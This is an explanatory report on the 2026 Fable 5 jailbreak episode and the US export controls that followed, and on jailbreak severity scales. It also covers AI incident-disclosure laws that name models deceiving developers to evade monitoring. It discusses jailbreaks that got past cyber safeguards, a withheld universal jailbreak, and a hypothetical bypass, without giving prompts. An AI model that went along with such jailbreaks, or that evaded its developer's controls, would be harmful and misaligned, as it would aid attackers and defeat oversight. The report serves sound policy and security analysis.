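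Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Lutnick did not explicitly order a shutdown, but he seems to have understood that the order would have that effect. In a Wall Street Journal account quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model could not be out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

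### How the report reached Washington

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. He did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every lab's leading models worried him. This account comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon.

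Other reports conflict with this account. thezvi collects several, including a Financial Times report that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday about frontier models in general, not Anthropic in particular. But a White House official told WIRED that Jassy called Bessent on Friday about Fable 5 specifically. It is also unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House asked. WIRED's reporter heard that Amazon routinely tests models that run on its systems. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

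At least five companies besides Amazon called senior government officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that all six had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak. No findings from the other five companies have appeared, so they may have called only to express alarm.

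According to the fullest account, Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But the government learned of it within three days of the launch, before there was a fix or the two companies had agreed on how serious the finding was.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a statute on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on items that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He did not describe the jailbreak or identify the military-intelligence uses he had in mind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether letting someone send prompts to a model is an export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, later told a House committee that the order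 had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the clearest public explanation in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". He said it wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic patched the flaw. A person familiar with the government's thinking similarly told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Both were defending the administration, but they objected to Anthropic's response at least as much as to the jailbreak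 itself.

The administration also had other grievances against Anthropic. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened the company with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said suspected Chinese access was also part of the reason for the June order. thezvi, relying on The Verge, thinks this confuses the order with the earlier incident. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, and describe a long quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of its models. The Amazon report may therefore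 have given officials an opportunity to do something some of them already wanted to do, which makes it risky to draw general lessons about jailbreak reports from this case.

### What Anthropic disclosed and left out

In its first statement, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It described the technique as a potential, narrow jailbreak. It also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

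In its first statement, Anthropic did not mention Amazon or say that officials had asked it to withdraw the model before issuing the order. It gave no attack success rate, so readers could not tell whether the technique worked almost every time or once in fifty tries. It also left out that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which it disclosed in its second statement, on 30 June. Anthropic wrote the first statement within hours of losing its two best models and may not have wanted to name a partner, but its failure to mention the exploit code is harder to excuse. It had already reviewed the report it believed lay behind the order, and the code was the detail that least fit its description of the findings as minor.

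The second statement gave much more detail. Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company also announced the new classifier, which blocks the technique over 99 per cent of the time but raises more false alarms. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic still did not say how often the technique had worked before the fix, how many cases the 99 per cent figure was based on, or how many more harmless requests the classifier stopped.

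The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. Its verdict reached the public through Anthropic, and it concerns the safeguards in general. Outside support for the other main claims is uneven:

| Claim | Who makes it | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| The test code contained known or planted flaws | Moussouris | Anthropic also calls the flaws previously known |
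| Weaker models can find the same flaws | Anthropic | Security professionals agree in general terms, mostly without having read the paper |
| Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration | Anthropic | No public confirmation |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | No public confirmation |
| The safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | CAISI researchers, as quoted by Anthropic | No separate public report from CAISI |

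Moussouris's account is the most useful here because she believed in June that she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that it is not paying her. She thinks the model was doing ordinary defensive work and that the technique did not get past a safeguard. In her view, trying to block that work would only make the model worse at defence. The extra false alarms suggest she was at least partly right. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained of tighter limits on coding after Fable 5 came back.

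But Fable 5 had refused the direct request, so some barrier did fail. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique got some of these through but not the dangerous ones. The best reply, which thezvi raises and then rejects, is that keepers should worry when a bear gets out of its cage, even if it eats only two flowers. Anthropic's comparison shows that Fable 5 did nothing on Amazon's tasks that weaker models couldn't do. It doesn't show what the technique would have achieved on harder tasks, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can do doesn't test whether the technique gives access to Mythos-level skill.

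thezvi proposes an experiment that would settle the question. Take real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not, and see whether somebody using the Amazon technique on Fable 5 does better than people using those weaker models. He expects no difference. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published such a test, although it would have been far more informative than a list of models that could do the easy version.

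### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that the talks had made "significant progress", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5, the version the researchers had jailbroken, stayed off longer than Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The government was evidently deciding who could be trusted with the underlying model, as well as whether the jailbreak still worked.

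Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June in return for three commitments from Anthropic, listed in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

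No public estimate exists of the cost of the 18 days of controls. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to list its shares. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government. Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, and the administration refused. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said companies had begun signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their own software lost access to it for two weeks, although nobody had reported a jailbreak of that version. Yet none of the public accounts describes an attack that used the Amazon technique.

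### Whether evidence of severity helped

The episode arguably rewards labs that can quickly show how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic compared its model with others, brought in an outside expert, trained a classifier and got its product back in under three weeks. A lab with no testing staff would have struggled to do any of this. President Trump praised the company on 19 June for responding "very quickly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

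The dates don't fit this reading well. Anthropic made its central argument to officials on the first day: the jailbreak was simple, and other models could do the same. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* summarises a Politico account that officials were "unmoved" because they thought Amazon's findings were proof enough. The outside review may even have done harm. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, relays an unnamed source's claim that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris annoyed the White House, which regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Trump's praise did not end the controls, and they stayed in place for two weeks after about 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that Fable 5 gave no unique advantage.

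By the end of those two weeks, Anthropic had a fix, had made commitments about future releases and was negotiating through somebody else. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). Private test results may also have persuaded officials, since Anthropic reviewed the evidence with them throughout. Still, the public record suggests that acting on the report mattered more than proving it was minor. thezvi thinks the government's case was nonsense but argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and disputed the request afterwards. That might have prevented the order and the suspension of Mythos 5, but it would also have taught officials that an unproven claim is enough to remove a product.

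The shared severity scale and the reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks came only after the suspension. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument on 12 June but probably would not have ended it, because some officials were judging the model by what Mythos could do at its best, while Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by what it had produced.

### Whether openness was punished

Amazon reported this jailbreak, and Anthropic had not announced it, so the suspension does not clearly show that the government punished openness about jailbreaks or that labs and researchers will now say less. The worst consequence for Amazon was that its own engineers joked that the company had "snitched". A company that wants to hurt a competitor might conclude that reporting jailbreaks of the competitor's models to the government is an effective way to do it.

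Anthropic had also been open about how dangerous its model could be, warning for months about the cyber abilities of Mythos. It then had to argue that ordinary models could do the same as Fable 5, an irony that The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Other labs could reasonably learn from this to be vaguer about what their models can do, but the restrictions followed capability more closely than candour. Vagueness would not have protected OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners on 26 June, at the government's request, although there had been no comparable jailbreak report.

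The effect on openness is easier to see among outsiders. On 24 July the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said that he had a universal jailbreak but would withhold it because publishing it risked more bans. He had apparently been more open in June, when, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he got past Fable 5's safeguards. His July claim is unverified, and he could have made it without having a working jailbreak.

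If he was telling the truth, he withheld the prompt because he feared that publishing a jailbreak might make everyone lose access to the model, however its developer responded. A cautious researcher would also withhold the prompt from the public before a fix, so his decision does harm only if he kept it from the developer too. In that case, the safeguards would stay broken until someone less worried about bans found the same jailbreak.

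## Grading how serious an attack is

In June 2026 Anthropic called the Amazon jailbreak narrow, while US officials called it a threat to national security. They had no agreed scale for grading its severity. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum published a very similar framework in November.

### Why the grade comes first

A lab has to judge at least roughly how serious an attack is before deciding what to publish. The grade determines how fast engineers must work on a fix, and therefore how long an embargo is likely to last. It also determines who needs to know. If a jailbreak would help skilled attackers break into hospital networks, the lab should probably warn governments and other labs. If it yields only material from a beginner's textbook, a line in the next system card may be enough. A lab that has privately graded an attack as high can't honestly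 call it minor in public, which is a good reason to write the grade down before anyone drafts the announcement. Anthropic argues that a shared standard would help developers sort new findings and describe the risk consistently to governments and industry partners.

Grading matters more because labs can't expect to block every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written by a security practitioner, reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The prompts that get through may be hard to find or may give an attacker nothing worth having, so labs still have to work out which ones matter.

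### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, one CJS-4 finding would be as serious as 64 CJS-1 findings, so a lab that reported only the average level would obscure its most serious findings.

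The level depends on four scores, which Anthropic calls axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, including other public models. It runs from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- **Breadth of capability gain** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
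- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

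Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists twenty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert's judgement to identify those two. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak could therefore be very useful to a veteran hacker and still take a prompting specialist a week to get working.

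The grader first scores a jailbreak's capability gain. If that score is zero, the finding is CJS-0, no matter how broad or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which the lab may raise but never lower. Anthropic's possible reasons for raising it include the following: the jailbreak produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable; there is no quick way to block it; or it is much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings.

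Two of Anthropic's examples are at opposite ends of its severity scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. Anthropic rates a tutorial example of SQL injection, a very old kind of attack on databases, as CJS-0.

The comparison with other models also helps determine what Fable 5's safeguards should block. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The middle two, high-risk and low-risk, cover work that helps both attackers and defenders. Finding flaws counts as high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it, when other widely available models can't easily find them. Otherwise it counts as low-risk. Many low-risk requests still fall within the safety margin, so a jailbreak that unlocks only these does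 bypass a safeguard but provides little or no capability gain.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework against different jailbreaks and wants it to help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first. The Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

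It too has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up the severity half, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up the likelihood half. The two halves combine into a final rating from low to critical. The end points differ from Anthropic's in several places:

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 3: the model attacks about as capably as one with no safeguards |
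| Breadth or scope | 0 if it works on one flaw only; high if it works on many targets or tasks | 0 if it works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it; 3 if it works unchanged in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of use | Low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries; high if it works within a try or two | 0 if knowledgeable people must steer it; 3 if a novice can run a largely automated attack |
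| Ease of discovery | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full score if public | 0 if finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Ordinary policies and standard cybersecurity ratings apply |
| How the scores combine | Sum of four, which the lab may then raise | Severity and likelihood combine, with capability gain as both floor and ceiling |

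Capability gain probably affects the Forum's rating more than it affects the rating in Anthropic's draft. In the draft, scoring stops if the gain is zero, but a jailbreak with even a small gain can add full scores on the other three axes. Suppose a public prompt works on everything at the first try but improves only slightly on existing tools. If one grader scores its gain as zero and another as one, their ratings could be several levels apart. If the Forum's ceiling works as Tom's Hardware describes it, a small gain should keep the rating down however easy the jailbreak is to find.

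The top scores for capability gain also measure slightly different things. Anthropic's 4 depends on how much the jailbreak helps an expert, while the Forum's 3 depends on how close the jailbroken model comes to an unrestricted one. Suppose a model with no safeguards would be only a little better than public tools. A jailbreak that removed all of that model's restrictions could score a 3 on a literal reading of the Forum's scale, but would fall well short of Anthropic's 4.

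Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but it could not confirm that the company helped write the framework.

### One jailbreak on both scales

Suppose a security researcher spends an afternoon on a leading model, using an ordinary account, and finds a wording that gets past its cyber safeguards. The model then works as well as it would with no safeguards, and it beats public tools by enough to help experienced attackers. The same wording works for finding flaws, writing malware and most other kinds of attack. It succeeds on the first try, and a beginner could use it to start an attack that runs by itself. The researcher tells only the lab.

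On Anthropic's scale, this jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and close to the maximum for breadth and ease of weaponization. It scores 0 for discoverability, because a trusted reporter is keeping it secret. On the Forum's scale, it scores 3 for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Its discovery score is less clear, but a fair grader would choose 1 or 2. The search took an afternoon and needed no special access, so 0 is too low, but nobody can look the technique up, so 3 is too high. The Forum's discovery score seems more realistic, because somebody else could find the same wording just as quickly.

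If the researcher posts the jailbreak online, its discoverability rises to the maximum on both scales, even though the model hasn't changed. On Anthropic's scale, the jailbreak then matches the public prompt rated CJS-4. A lab therefore can't cite a secret jailbreak's grade as proof that publishing the method would be safe, because publication would raise the grade.

A lab that uses non-disclosure agreements to keep researchers from publishing attacks can also score those attacks lower for discoverability than a lab that allows publication, even if the two models are equally weak. The lower score is reasonable if it is meant to describe the risk today, but it's a poor basis for comparing the labs. It would also be perverse for a lab to cite the low score as a reason to keep its agreements strict.

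If the wording works only for one flaw in one program, Anthropic's breadth score falls to 0. The Forum's scope score also falls to 0 if nobody can adapt the technique. The lower breadth score would probably lower the provisional level on Anthropic's scale, but the lab can raise it again if the flaw is new, critical and present in software that millions of people use. Without that rule, the total score would understate the seriousness of a narrow jailbreak that had produced one very dangerous result.

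### How Log4Shell falls to zero

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a real software flaw, to show how a grade can fall over time. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to keep logs, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. According to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, researchers at Alibaba discovered it on 24 November 2021, when no patch existed. It immediately got 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws and the model for both jailbreak scales.

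Anthropic imagines somebody jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021. It assumes no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. It then imagines the same jailbreak today, when Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same work in both cases, but the ratings differ because the baseline, meaning what attackers could do without the jailbreak, has changed.

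Only the jailbreak's rating drops to zero. A server still running the old version of Log4j is as open to attack as it was in 2021, and the flaw's CVSS score is still 10. Someone who read "CJS-0" as "harmless" would confuse the danger of the flaw with the help the model gives in finding it.

The grade in this example also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Alibaba's researchers had already found Log4Shell by the December of Anthropic's scenario, so a well-staffed attacker might have done so too. The jailbroken model would have been a huge advance over other tools, but its main advantages over a team of good researchers would have been speed and lower cost. Speed alone can matter a great deal, and Anthropic gives credit for speeding up experts, but two honest graders could disagree about how much credit to give.

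### When every model has the same weakness

The baseline for cyberattacks is moving quickly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* covers a UK AI Security Institute analysis of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On cyber tasks, these models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on a set of 70 tasks. The institute treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller number of tests, which simulated attacks on whole networks.

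If the gap stays at that size, a jailbreak that unlocks a unique ability in January could provide little or no capability gain by August, even if the lab had fixed nothing. The lab could delay its report, grade the finding against the new baseline and truthfully announce a low score. A published grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools and models used for comparison. If the lab grades the attack again later, readers should also see the grade from when it was found.

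Labs can also underrate a jailbreak that works on many companies' models. Suppose three labs have equally capable models and the same wording gets past the safeguards of all three. If each lab counts the other two jailbroken models among the tools that attackers already have, it can score the capability its own model adds as zero. Each can then say that fixing its own model would achieve little, although together the labs have given attackers an ability that nobody had before.

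Widespread weaknesses can get low grades even when neither of these scales is used. CERT/CC described two jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", although one affected products from eight companies and the other affected products from seven. That may have been fair to what each jailbreak produced, but attackers could use the same methods almost everywhere, so fixing one product would have left many others vulnerable.

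The main argument for the moving baseline is that it helps a lab see where its effort will do the most good. If attackers can get the same help from a free model without safeguards, blocking a jailbreak protects hardly anybody, and the engineers would do better to work on one that gives attackers something new. On the Forum's scale, a zero means that the lab should handle the problem through its usual policies, though the Forum warns that the problem may still be harmful. Anthropic's right to raise a grade may help with weaknesses that are more serious in combination, although it is unclear whether a lab can use it once the scoring has stopped at zero.

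This defence works for one lab deciding what to fix, but not for anyone who wants to know how secure the industry is. When a jailbreak works on several labs' models, each lab could leave out of its baseline any model that is dangerous only because of that jailbreak. The baseline would still include scanners and models that anyone can use for attacks without a jailbreak. All three labs in the example would then have to record a gain.

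The security vendor 0DIN uses a score that rises as a weakness spreads. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*),

where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* is the share of models affected, *R* is the share of subjects to which a user can redirect the technique, and *F* is how fully the model produces the forbidden content. In 0DIN's example the technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 80 per cent. It scores 6.95. If it affected only one vendor and one model, it would score about 5.05, and if it affected all of them, 8.4. But the formula has no term for capability gain, so a technique that extracts textbook material from every model could outscore one that extracts something truly dangerous from a single model. The two kinds of score would be more useful side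 by side than either would be alone.

### Labs grading themselves

Some software vendors score their own flaws, and Resilient Cyber warns that a framework owned by the companies whose models it covers will have the same credibility problem. A public rubric partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about unpublished criteria. A researcher who gets a low grade can ask which axis lowered it, and others can check whether the lab has graded similar findings the same way.

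Anthropic's rule against lowering a grade applies only after somebody has added up the four scores, so a lab that wants a low grade can still choose low scores. The obvious one to understate is capability gain, since a zero there makes the other three irrelevant. It's also the hardest score for an outsider to check. To know whether a jailbroken model performs like one without safeguards, a tester needs access to the version without safeguards, and labs give that to very few people.

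It is reasonable for labs to give the first grade, though that grade need not be final. They know their models best, they can run the comparisons quickly, and somebody has to decide within hours whether to call in engineers. An outside researcher may also overrate a finding, particularly if a bounty depends on it.

An independent appeal would let a researcher take a disputed grade to somebody outside the lab. To judge it well, that person would need the prompt, the lab's comparison with other tools and some access to the unrestricted model. CAISI could do the technical work, but it belongs to the department that imposed the export controls on Fable 5, so a lab might hesitate to send it a finding that could turn out to be critical. A panel outside government would avoid that problem, but it would have to persuade the labs to give it access. Because appeals take time, the lab could act on the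 higher of the two grades until the panel decides, so that a dispute wouldn't delay a fix.

Resilient Cyber would move the framework itself to a neutral body, preferably OWASP. This non-profit publishes guidance on software security and is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general, now at version 0.8. The author, a founding member of that project, admits to being biased. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, so the labs would share influence with banks, universities and government agencies. The author mainly fears that each lab and regulator will develop its own scale and leave everyone else to translate between them.

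Outsiders can also test the models themselves, as FAR.AI did in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It ranks each model's safeguards as a whole, so it can't settle a dispute over how serious one jailbreak is. But if a lab graded nearly all its findings as low severity and its model was among the cheapest to break, readers would have good reason to question the grades.

### Risks the scales leave out

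Both scales cover only cyber misuse. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would have no CJS level, even though it could be much worse than anything in Anthropic's examples. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also leave out fraud and scams that involve no malware, so a jailbreak that helped someone defraud pensioners would probably not count either.

Cyber is a sensible place to start because graders can measure capability gain fairly directly. They can give the jailbroken model and its competitors the same software and see which find the flaws. In biology, checking whether a model's instructions work could take months of laboratory experiments, which might be dangerous. Attackers might also use a detailed public biology rubric to learn which kinds of help are worth looking for.

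Graders can still use a rougher scale when seriousness is difficult to measure. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN extended its score in March 2026 to chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and other harms. Each part of the score measures from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content the model produced. That is easier to measure than capability gain, but it doesn't show whether the content is correct or whether an attacker could have found it in a library. FAR.AI's cost estimates also cover chemical and biological misuse, so graders could combine the two and ask how much useful help an attacker would get for the money.

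The scales also leave out where a customer has deployed the model. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on an agent that can change a company's live systems. Kumari reports that Microsoft also thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. A lab can't know how every customer has set up its model, so it can't account for these differences in a single grade. Customers would have to adjust the grade themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did with CVSS.

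CVSS also shows the risk of acting on a severity score alone. For years US federal agencies used it to set deadlines for fixing software, although it left out whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could even reach it. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with a decision method that considers more context. Security teams can also use a separate estimate of the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A similar estimate for jailbreaks would need records of real misuse, most of which the labs hold.

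## What the law requires a lab to reveal

A lab that rates a jailbreak of its own model as critical may still have no legal duty to tell anyone. The main American laws on AI incidents mostly apply after somebody has been hurt, and none of them mentions jailbreaks. The European Union goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to attack those models and keep records of the results.

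The duties to test a product, to tell a regulator and to tell the public are separate. A government could make a carmaker crash-test every model without asking to see the results. It could also require a report of every fatal accident without requiring crash tests, or make the company publish a safety summary that no inspector checks. AI laws combine these duties in different ways, so a lab that truthfully says it meets its reporting obligations may have revealed very little.

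### Europe

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. The provider must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which regulates these models for the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

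A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines that define "undue delay". A lab has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

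The AI Office can learn about attacks that harmed nobody. Providers must keep technical documentation that covers their evaluation results and adversarial testing, and give it to the office on request. Signatories also send the office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and must update it if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries of these reports when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information.

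### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside testers, and then to follow it. The law doesn't itself require them to attack their models, but if a developer commits in its framework to a month of red-teaming before each release, it is legally obliged to do it. This gives labs a reason to promise less and to write vaguely.

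The developer must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as that report. The report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved. The statute does not require an attack success rate or a count of jailbreaks.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of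 AI that includes chatbots. A lab therefore can't excuse dangerous output under SB 53 by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, as it could on Anthropic's severity scale.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

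- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can occur without anyone being harmed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to cases that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because of the narrowing, SB 53 would not require a lab to report the theft of its model weights until somebody was injured.

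Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary of them with the names removed. In documents they have to publish, labs may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, unless the lab wrote a summary that never mentioned the attack and so had nothing to redact.

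SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it does little for an outside red-teamer who has signed an NDA.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required labs to report a critical failure of technical controls if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak could arguably have met that test. The law firm Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amended act adopted California's narrower approach to incidents.

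New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The report can be brief. IRMI, which publishes guidance for insurers, says it includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

Illinois's SB 315 has substantially the same core requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A lab therefore can't delay the deadline by postponing its final conclusion.

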